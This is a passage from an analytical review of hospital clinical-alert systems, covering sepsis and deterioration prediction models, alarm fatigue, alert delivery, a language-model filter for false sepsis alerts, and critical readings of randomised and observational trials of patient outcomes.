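Response rates for prediction alerts vary widely. The table combines figures from Amusa and colleagues, AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024).

| System | Type of model | Alerts | Response |
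|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS at two Duke hospitals | Points added up | 175,357 in a year | Nurses ignored 86% |
| Epic Sepsis Model at Yale | Statistical, not deep learning | Over 140,000 in ten months | Staff acknowledged 13% |
| TREWS at five hospitals | Machine learning | 31,591 in two years | Staff evaluated 89% |
| COMPOSER at two San Diego emergency departments | Deep learning | About 235 a month | Nurses acknowledged 94% |

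The two systems with the most alerts had the lowest response rates, as both explanations of alarm fatigue predict. At Duke, some patients triggered more than 100 NEWS alerts in 24 hours, while nurses in San Diego each received an average of 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month. But the systems also differed in accuracy, staff training and alert delivery, so the number of alerts may explain only part of the difference in response rates.

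The Yale figure warrants particular caution because AgileMD supplies the software for eCART, a competing score. The company reports that nurses at Yale completed a sepsis screen or recorded their level of concern for over 90% of patients with a raised eCART score. If so, staff who ignored most alerts from one system responded to nearly all from another. That would mean fatigue depends on the alert as well as the person, but the two figures measure different things, and Yale managers tracked whether nurses completed the eCART steps.

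Acknowledging an alert also takes only a click. Nurses answered more than half of the COMPOSER alerts with "Will Notify MD Immediately", which is a better sign of action. Among patients who had sepsis, those with this response received antibiotics about seven hours sooner than those whose nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". This doesn't prove that notifying the doctor sped up treatment, since nurses would naturally choose that response for patients who looked more obviously infected.

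Staff using TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Henry and colleagues note that with other systems, staff usually respond to only 6 to 45% of alerts, or hospitals need dedicated staff to handle them. At least one of these researchers is affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

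There is little evidence on whether staff respond less to alerts over time. Nurses' responses to COMPOSER stayed about the same for five months, and Henry and colleagues report that use of TREWS remained high over two years. But these are two of the most carefully introduced systems, and hospitals that switch off an unpopular one may never publish its response rates. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in that first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people who really were very ill, but even accurate alerts can overload staff when too few people are available to respond.

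Clinicians often have good reasons for dismissing an alert. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians reported dismissing Epic's sepsis alert when they were already assessing the patient for sepsis, when another team was caring for the patient, or when the alert interrupted urgent care. Many trainee doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) also found their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. A high override rate can therefore mean that staff are paying attention to the alerts and the alerts are poor.

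### Who should receive the alert, and in what form?

Hospitals can change how they deliver alerts without changing the model. The most common form is a pop-up that staff must answer before they can continue, which is hard to miss but interrupts other work. Showing a score on a dashboard avoids the interruption, but staff may never look at it. The Australian doctors mostly missed passive alerts like this, and a randomised trial of one passive display found no benefit to patients.

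A ranked worklist suits staff whose job includes reviewing it. Amusa and colleagues describe one that pharmacists used to find patients at risk of harm from drugs. However, staff still need time to act on the list. At Duke, case managers discussed patients whom a model had flagged as likely to be readmitted, but could intervene for only about a quarter of them.

Sending alerts to a separate team protects ward nurses from interruptions. After its experience with NEWS, Duke tried this for sepsis and then for general deterioration. In April 2026, DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reported on a machine learning model for step-down units, which provide more care than a general ward. The model estimates each patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours. At Duke University Hospital, the software pages the charge nurse of the patient response team, who received 3,966 pages about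 1,437 hospital stays in just under 11 months. That averages about 12 a day, but DIHI gives the rate as 8.7, perhaps because the team had lengthened the refractory period from four hours to six and excluded patients receiving only comfort care.

The model at Duke Raleigh Hospital sends 2.3 pages a day. A nurse who rounds across the units responds by reading the patient's record, briefly assessing the patient, and calling for help if necessary. One person can learn how reliable the alerts are and notice when several concern the same patient. But the nurse's time costs money, and DIHI has not yet published how often the pages lead to a change in care. Amusa and colleagues found reports of high engagement with Sepsis Watch, whose dashboard Duke's rapid response nurses monitor, but no figures.

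The San Diego team instead sent COMPOSER's alerts to bedside nurses. An emergency physician there may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only after opening that patient's record. Nurses open their patients' records far more often. A nurse who sees an alert decides whether to involve the doctor. This works best when alerts are rare, as they were in San Diego.

A fourth option is to contact several people at once. After a surgical intensive care unit introduced an alert that let nurses call residents, pharmacists and charge nurses to the bedside, the time to antibiotics for septic shock fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The study was small and had no concurrent control group, so the change could have had other causes.

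Better design may also help a little. *Alert to Action* (2023) describes new sepsis alerts at Ochsner Health, with a shared checklist that shows each team member what the others have decided. Staff acted on 16.46% of these alerts, compared with an average of 8.4 to 12.1% for the health system's best-practice alerts overall. A comparison with Ochsner's earlier sepsis alerts would have been more informative, because staff may take any sepsis alert more seriously than a routine reminder.

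### Do reasons for the score help?

Many developers list the factors that raised a patient's score, hoping that staff will trust the score more. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of clinicians' views, includes a lack of transparency among the reasons for poor acceptance. But the 20 doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS did not think that understanding the calculation would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at such lists during a shift. They trusted the system because they had seen it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could question its developers and adjust its sensitivity. All 20 worked at one hospital where the system was already popular, so they may have been less sceptical than most.

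These findings are easier to reconcile if "reasons" can mean either how the model calculated the risk or what is wrong with the patient. The first may be of little use at the bedside, but a nurse can use the second to decide what to check. The 2025 review found that clinicians valued alerts that came with specific actions. Duke plans to add the second kind of information to its pages, as short flags for the type of problem a patient may have, but has no results yet.

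At clinicians' request, TREWS's developers also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sends an alert, so that staff can verify the problem themselves. This probably increases trust, but it reduces the early warning that is the main reason for using a prediction model.

### Reducing false alerts with a language model

The most direct remedy is to send fewer useless alerts. The simplest way is to silence repeat alerts, and the findings on repeated reminders support this, but it can also silence useful alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing repeats for Epic's second sepsis model, AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alerts blocked later ones nearer the onset of sepsis.

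COMPOSER already withholds predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second check for patients whose scores are near the alert threshold. The combined system works as follows:

1. COMPOSER calculates a score from 0 to 1. Above 0.75 the system sends an alert, and below 0.5 it does not.
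2. For scores in between, a language model called Mixtral 8x7B searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it.
3. Separate calculators use these findings to rank the possible diagnoses by likelihood.
4. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The team tested this on the records of 1,746 emergency visits and then on live data from 754 more, comparing it with COMPOSER alone at its usual threshold of 0.6.

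| | Past records: COMPOSER alone | Past records: with language model | Live data: COMPOSER alone | Live data: with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |
| PPV | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

On live data, false alerts fell by three-quarters with no loss of sensitivity. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean a false alert about every six hours instead of every hour and a half. The language model did much worse at identifying sepsis from the notes alone, with a sensitivity of 34.4%, so the gain came from combining it with the prediction model.

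About 18% of the live visits in the study involved sepsis, a far higher rate than in most emergency departments, and PPV would be lower where sepsis is rarer. The notes contain the doctors' own thinking, so some correct alerts may only flag sepsis that a doctor already suspects. The study compared the alerts themselves, so it can't show whether nurses responded to a larger share of them.

Other evidence suggests that clinical notes help reduce false positives. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a sepsis detection model that drew 73% of its inputs from clinical notes and produced 39.6% fewer false positives than the best rule-based alternative.

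### circEWS and intensive care alarms

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues developed circEWS, described in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), partly to address the large number of monitor alarms in intensive care. A monitor usually checks one measurement against one limit, whereas circEWS combines 112 variables. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which performed better overall than the deep networks the team tried.

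circEWS, which was trained on 36,098 intensive care admissions in Bern, Switzerland, estimates every five minutes the risk that a patient's circulation will fail within eight hours. Failure here means a raised lactate together with either low blood pressure or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. After an alert, the system sends no more alerts for 30 minutes. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, it can alert again immediately.

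In tests on past records, circEWS predicted 90% of circulatory failures, and 82% more than two hours ahead. Hyland and colleagues calculate that a doctor who answered every alert would check each patient once every two eight-hour shifts, or about 1.5 times a day. The San Francisco monitors sounded far more often, at 187 audible alarms per bed per day, but monitors also warn of dangerous heart rhythms, breathing problems and loose sensors, which circEWS does not cover. The circEWS alerts would add to the total unless a hospital could safely switch off some of its existing alarms, and a test on past records can't show whether that would be safe.

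### Can a false alert still be useful?

An alert counts as false in the PPV if the predicted event doesn't follow, even if the patient needed attention for another reason. Two clinicians reviewed 50 patients for whom the combined COMPOSER system had sent a false alert, and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. If that percentage held for all the system's false alerts, about 82% of alerts on the past records would have been for patients with sepsis or a suspected infection, compared with the official PPV of 52.9%.

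*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* found a similar gap. Among 3,532 hospital stays in which the model would have sent an alert, sepsis began within the next 48 hours in only 6.9%, but 29.1% involved a related test, treatment or outcome, such as antibiotics or a move to intensive care.

This is a fair objection to judging alerts by PPV alone, but neither study shows that the alerts would have helped. The two clinicians who reviewed the COMPOSER cases were authors of the study. A suspected infection is one of the conditions for an alert when a patient's score is between 0.5 and 0.75, so the design partly explains why many false alerts involved one. In the ward study, the most common event by far was a test for infection (23.9%). Doctors ordered those tests without seeing any alert, and many patients without an alert presumably had them too.

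PPV can also make alerts look more useful than they are, because it counts alerts about patients doctors are already treating. A better measure is how often staff change what they do because of an alert, and the few available figures are low. In a study of hospitalised children, *The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records*, 12% of 244 alerts led to an intervention. The figure was 24.4% for alerts about infections from catheters and other lines, and 5.6% for alerts about newborn sepsis and general deterioration.

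## What have randomised trials found about patient outcomes?

In a randomised trial of hospital alerts, researchers randomly choose the patients whose staff will see the alerts. If the trial is large enough, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in deaths probably comes from the alerts. These trials have had mixed results, and most tested something simpler than a deep network.

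### Why researchers randomise wards

Drug trials usually randomise individual patients. This is harder with alerts, because the same nurse may care for patients in both groups. After several sepsis alerts, she may start checking all her patients for sepsis, including those whose alerts are hidden. This effect, called contamination, makes care in the two groups more alike and can hide a real benefit. Most large trials therefore randomise whole wards or groups of rooms, called clusters.

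Randomising wards takes more patients. People on the same ward share staff, routines and often types of illness, so each extra patient adds less information than one from a different ward. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if patients on the same ward are no more alike than patients on different wards. With m patients on each ward, a simple two-group trial needs more patients by this factor:

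1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 350 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 4.5, so the 350 patients provide as much information as 78 unrelated ones.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without alerts and the wards switch them on in a random order until all have them. Hospitals like this design because no ward misses out and technical staff can install the system in stages. It is also more reliable than comparing one hospital before and after it introduces alerts. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time can strongly distort such a comparison.

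The main weakness is that most patients with alerts come from later in the trial. In the invented example below, a trial runs on three wards during an epidemic. Without alerts, the death rate would rise from 2% in the first period to 5% in the fourth. The alerts prevent one death in five.

| Death rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0% | 2.4% (alerts) | 3.2% (alerts) | 4.0% (alerts) |
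| Ward B | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% (alerts) | 4.0% (alerts) |
| Ward C | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% (alerts) |

If each ward has the same number of patients in each period, the average death rate is 2.7% without alerts and 3.5% with them, so the alerts look harmful. Comparing wards within the same period gives the right answer. In period 2, the death rate in Ward A is a fifth lower than in the other two wards. Researchers therefore use a statistical model that separates the effect of time from the effect of the alerts. The usual model assumes that the epidemic affects all wards equally. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

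### SCREEN and its three-item rule

This problem arose in SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial of sepsis alerts at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes nine groups of five wards. All 45 wards began with hidden alerts, and another group was due to switch to visible alerts every two months.

The alerts in SCREEN came from a simple rule, not a machine learning model. The rule used breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and mental state. If two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospitals expected staff to acknowledge the alert, document it and possibly act.

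The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. The results below come from Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
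|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 | |
| Died in hospital within 90 days (primary outcome) | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

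The raw death rates were almost identical, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The whole estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the effects of the pandemic. If the adjusted estimate is right, the alerts prevented one hospital death for every 206 patients admitted.

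Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the trial's published article for never discussing whether a statistically significant result was also clinically significant. It also objects that the article's conclusion omits the raw difference in death rates and the fact that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. The trial counted a patient who went home and died there within 90 days as a survivor.

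Staff did respond to the alerts. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. Staff also gave new antibiotics more often (80.8% versus 72.2%), which might explain the rise in *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

The increases in emergency calls and dialysis are harder to explain. If they happened because patients were sicker later in the trial, the adjustment was incomplete, which may have hidden some of the benefit. If the alerts caused them, the extra treatment harmed some patients.

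### CONCERN and the nurses' own worry

CONCERN, a machine learning system, estimates risk from how nurses document care. A worried nurse tends to take extra measurements and write extra notes, often before the patient's vital signs change much. Every hour, a gradient-boosted tree model uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours. The system shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the record. Nurses, physicians and other prescribers see the icon but are not required to respond to it.

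Unlike a sepsis model that only tells doctors what they already suspect, CONCERN shows the nurse's concern to the rest of the team.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units, 37 to show the CONCERN icon and 37 to provide usual care. The primary outcomes were deaths in hospital and length of stay.

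| | Icon shown | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Death as the first event | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Sepsis as the first event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned intensive care transfer as the first event | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

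The ratios for death, sepsis and transfer are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur among patients still at risk. The widely quoted 35.6% reduction in the risk of death comes from the hazard ratio for death. NEJM Clinician gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These raw rates probably overstate the effect, because the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine. The hazard ratio adjusts for time in intensive care.

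A more serious problem is that the analysis followed each patient only to the first event. If a patient was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there a week later, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death. More patients in the CONCERN group had such transfers, so more later deaths in that group would have gone uncounted.

Dividing the CONCERN group's deaths and transfers by their hazard ratios gives a rough estimate of the numbers expected without CONCERN, about 281 deaths and 404 transfers. The group had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. In the worst case, the extra transfers were all patients who would have died on the ward and instead died in intensive care, leaving total deaths unchanged. That is very unlikely, since earlier intensive care probably saved some of them. But the 35.6% figure doesn't measure the reduction in all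 hospital deaths, which could be considerably smaller.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before their first event. If a red icon prompted doctors to have a discussion with a dying patient that led to such an order, the trial would not count that patient's death, which could also make CONCERN look more effective than it was.

### A small sepsis trial and a large electrocardiogram trial

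A much smaller trial in San Francisco reported an even larger effect. Between December 2016 and February 2017, researchers randomised 142 patients in two intensive care units. A machine learning model from the company Dascena calculated each patient's risk of severe sepsis every hour, mainly from vital signs. When the score passed 80 out of 100, the charge nurse received a phone call and assessed the patient using the hospital's usual sepsis procedure. An older, rule-based detector monitored patients in both groups.

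The primary outcome, average hospital stay, was 10.3 days with the model and 13.0 days without it (p = 0.042). Six of the 67 patients in the model group died, compared with 16 of the 75 in the control group. However, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the more common two-tailed test, the p-value for length of stay would be 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

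The death rate was 12 percentage points lower in the model group, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 24 when calculated from the counts. Only 31 of the 67 patients in that group received antibiotics, so earlier sepsis treatment is unlikely to have cut deaths in the whole group by 58%, and chance probably explains part of the result.

The strongest evidence for a deep network comes from Taiwan, though the network analysed electrocardiograms rather than health records. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received the network's report, and a warning if the network predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99).

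The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), which is reassuring because it was their physicians who received warnings. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. But the interval for the main result almost reaches 1, so the true benefit could be very small. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2% (hazard ratio 0.07, 0.01 to 0.56), but this interval is too wide to give a useful estimate.

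An older trial, reported in 2011, also used signals from the heart. Moorman (2022) traces the field back to it in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*. The trial included more than 3,000 newborns with very low birth weight, and deaths fell by about 20% when staff could see a risk score based on abnormal heart rate patterns that often precede sepsis.

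### Trials that found no benefit

The University of Virginia group behind the newborn trial later tested a similar idea in adults. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) studied 10,422 visits to an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery floor. The system, CoMET, uses heart and breathing signals, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate how far a patient's risk has risen. Screens displayed the scores, updated every 15 minutes.

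The trial's 2021 protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, divided the floor into 14 groups of rooms, to be randomised again every two months. If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor, but nobody had to act. Research staff planned to join ward rounds to explain the scores.

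The primary outcome was the number of hours without deterioration in the first 21 days, out of a possible 504. Patients who died scored zero. Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference between the groups.

However, staff moved 11% of patients into or out of rooms with a display, and sicker patients tended to move into them. The analysis stopped following patients when they moved. If a patient in a room without a display got worse, moved to a room with one and had a cardiac arrest the next day, the analysis would not count the arrest in the usual-care group. Such moves could have made usual care look safer than it was and hidden a benefit of the display. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against CoMET than a trial of its size would normally be.

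An earlier trial on general medical wards in St Louis shows that accurate alerts alone may not be enough to improve outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) reported that 10.4% of the 2,353 patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 without, so the alerts did identify a high-risk group. But among patients with alerts, telling a nurse about the risk did not change the proportion who died or went to intensive care.

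A trial in Chicago went further and sent a specialist to the patient. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-boosted model to find patients at risk of AKI before their creatinine rose, and randomised 180 patients individually. In the early-consultation group, a kidney specialist saw the patient and spoke to the treating team within six hours. The specialist advised on fluids, blood flow to the kidneys, drugs, electrolytes, nutrition and further tests, but the treating team didn't have to follow the advice.

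| | Early consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 89 | 91 |
| Average peak change in creatinine over 7 days (primary outcome) | +0.05 mg/dL | −0.03 mg/dL |
| Developed AKI | 42% | 36% |
| Developed stage 2 or 3 AKI | 19% | 13% |
| Died in hospital | 8 | 6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for risk group, the average peak change in creatinine was 0.08 mg/dL higher with early consultation. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.22. The trial had enough patients to detect a difference of 0.35 mg/dL, and the interval makes a benefit of that size very unlikely. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on dialysis or death.

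Doctors followed the early advice less often than the advice kidney specialists gave in the usual-care group. Those specialists saw patients only after AKI had developed. A treating team may see less reason to change a drug or order more fluid while creatinine is still normal. If so, earlier prediction could make it harder to persuade staff to act.

The choice of patients may also have affected the result. Churpek and colleagues set the minimum score at 0.01, partly to make enrolment easier, and 164 of the 180 patients were in the lower of two risk groups. Only 16% of all patients developed stage 2 or 3 AKI, so most had no severe injury to prevent.

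### Trials of faster treatment

Some trials mainly measured whether staff acted sooner. These trials need fewer patients than trials that measure deaths, because alerts can change the timing of treatment much more often than they prevent a death.

In *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya report that sepsis alerts led to more timely antibiotics and more accurate diagnosis in a randomised trial at an emergency department in Thailand. Faster antibiotics may save lives, but this result alone doesn't show that more patients survived.

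*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 US trial by Tarabichi and colleagues of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For one group, a machine learning warning appeared in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They spent 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's involvement together, so the warning alone may have achieved less.

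### What do the successful trials have in common?

The table compares the seven main trials in adults that measured patient outcomes.

| Trial | Model | Response | Treatment available | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Three-item rule | Staff expected to acknowledge and document | Antibiotics and fluids | Yes, after adjustment |
| San Francisco | Machine learning | Nurse assessed for sepsis | Antibiotics and fluids | Yes, but very small trial |
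| CONCERN | Gradient-boosted trees | None required | Depends on cause | Yes, with deaths partly counted |
| Taiwan | Deep network on electrocardiograms | Physician received a warning | Depends on cause | Yes |
| Virginia | Risk scores from monitor and record data | None required | Depends on cause | No |
| St Louis | Automated risk alert | Nurse received a warning | Depends on cause | No |
| Chicago | Gradient-boosted trees | Specialist visited, advice optional | No drug that reverses AKI | No |

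The type of model does not predict whether a trial succeeds. A trial of a three-item rule found fewer deaths after statistical adjustment, and gradient-boosted trees were tested in both a successful trial and an unsuccessful one.

Whether a trial required staff to respond doesn't predict benefit well either. CONCERN and CoMET both displayed a risk level and left staff to decide what to do, but only CONCERN reported a benefit. The Chicago trial arranged the most definite response, a specialist at the bedside, and found no benefit.

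Differences in the available treatment fit the results somewhat better. Both sepsis trials reported a benefit, and doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids. The AKI trial reported no benefit, and AKI has no comparable treatment. But these differences can't explain why CONCERN succeeded while the Virginia and St Louis trials failed, since staff in all three could call for much the same help.

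The trials' results most closely match whether care changed. Patients received more fluids in SCREEN, earlier antibiotics in San Francisco, more transfers to intensive care in CONCERN, and more intensive care in Taiwan. In St Louis the rate of intensive care transfer stayed the same, and in Chicago doctors often didn't follow the advice. This pattern is expected if alerts work only by changing treatment. It is less useful for planning, because a hospital can't know in advance whether its staff will respond.

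The seven trials are too few, and differ too much in size and quality, to separate these explanations. Taj and colleagues similarly conclude, from a partly different set of studies, that benefit seems to depend as much on who receives the alerts and how they respond as on the model's accuracy. A better test would give every ward the same model and randomise the response, for example a display on some wards and a visit from the rapid response team on others.

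### Has anyone tested a deep model on health records?

As of late 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested a deep learning risk model on health-record data and measured patient outcomes. Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to May 31, 2026, and found six randomised trials of artificial intelligence in general adult medicine. Three tested neural networks that read electrocardiograms, two tested machine learning alerts for sepsis, and one tested whether a language model improved doctors' diagnoses.

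The review may have missed trials. It excluded studies limited to intensive care or surgery, and it does not include CONCERN, which seems to meet its criteria. A small or recent trial of a deep model could therefore exist, but a large one would be hard to overlook because it would matter a great deal to companies selling these systems.

The first large result will probably come from VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial at four Korean hospitals. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The trial tests DeepCARS, a deep learning model from the Korean company VUNO, which employs some of the paper's authors. The model uses the history of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature) to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours.

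The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026. All four hospitals started with their usual early warning scores and switched to DeepCARS one at a time, about ten weeks apart. Each hospital set its threshold to give about as many alerts as its existing system, and the software silenced repeat alerts on the same day. The rapid response team reviewed each patient with an alert but did not have to treat them or take any other action. None of the hospitals had used DeepCARS before, so the trial also tested how well it works in new places.

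The primary outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward among patients whose score passes the threshold at least once. Before the switch, the software calculates scores but doesn't show them to staff, so the researchers can identify comparable patients in both phases. They planned for about 7,000 such patients among roughly 72,700 admissions and expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

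Those results could be hard to interpret. With only four hospitals, an unusual few months at one of them could distort the estimate, although the planned analysis corrects for the small number of clusters. Nurses may also measure vital signs more often once they can see the scores. More patients at fairly low risk would then pass the threshold at some point, and the arrest rate among patients who passed it would fall even if the alerts prevented no arrests. A planned analysis of all patients should help to detect this.

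Another concern is that the definition of cardiac arrest includes only arrests that require resuscitation. Under the protocol, one possible response to an alert is to recommend a do-not-resuscitate order. If alerts lead to more of these orders, recorded arrests could fall even if just as many patients die. Interpreting the primary outcome will therefore require data on deaths from all causes, which are a secondary outcome.

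The trial may also have too few arrests to give a clear result. Kim and colleagues assumed that 6.7% of high-risk patients would have an arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would reduce this to 4.0%. But in an earlier non-randomised study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, the usual-care figure was only 2.07%. If that rate applies here, a 40% reduction would mean about 72 arrests before the switch and 43 after it, instead of the planned 235 and 140, and the trial could easily miss a benefit of that size.

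## What do studies without randomisation show, and how far can they be trusted?

Hospitals usually switch on a prediction model without randomisation, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without alerts. They can use earlier patients at the same hospital, patients at hospitals still waiting for the system, patients whose alerts staff did not act on, or patients whose scores peaked just below the alert threshold. Any of these groups can differ from the patients they are compared with for reasons unrelated to the alerts.

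These studies still matter, because they supply almost all the evidence on whether deep learning models that read health records affect patient outcomes.

| System and place | Type of model | Comparison | Who did the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Deep | Before and after | Includes the model's developers |
| VitalCare, Jeonju (Korea) | Deep | Before and after | Includes staff of the vendor, AITRICS |
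| Kaiser Permanente, California | Logistic regression | Staggered rollout | Kaiser's own researchers |
| DeepCARS, three Korean hospitals | Deep | Staggered rollout | Four of nine authors work for the vendor, VUNO |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Ordinal logistic regression | Staggered rollout | The health system and its partner university |
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Machine learning | Alerts confirmed promptly or not | Includes the model's developers |
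| DeepCARS, Incheon (Korea) | Deep | Alerts acted on or not | Includes VUNO staff |
| Epic Deterioration Index, Stanford | Ordinal logistic regression | Just above and below the threshold | Academic researchers, none from Epic |

### Before and after: COMPOSER in San Diego

Two emergency departments began using COMPOSER, the network that gives no score for unfamiliar patients, on December 7, 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The share who died in hospital was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Chance could easily explain a difference of 0.8 percentage points between groups of this size.

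The published result is larger, a fall of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), because it compares the 9.5% with a projection. The team fitted a statistical model to the monthly death rates before the launch, using the season, longer trends, the number of emergency visits, COVID-19, and the patients' age, sex, other illnesses and organ failure. The model projected that without alerts the death rate would have been 11.4% in the months after the launch. More than half of the reported benefit (1.1 of the 1.9 points) comes from this projected rise. A rise is plausible, since the months after the launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the model was fitted to only 23 months of data, including at most two winters, both during the pandemic.

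A sepsis alert can also lower the death rate among sepsis patients without saving anyone, by changing who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a department diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a month and 10 of them die. Alerts then lead doctors to test and treat 10 more patients for sepsis, all with mild infections from which they would have recovered anyway. The department now has 110 sepsis patients and still 10 deaths, so the death rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

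The San Diego figures are consistent with this effect. The departments had 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, a rise of 11%. If all the extra patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, they alone would reduce the projected 11.4% to 10.3%. That reduction is an upper limit, because winter also brings more real infections.

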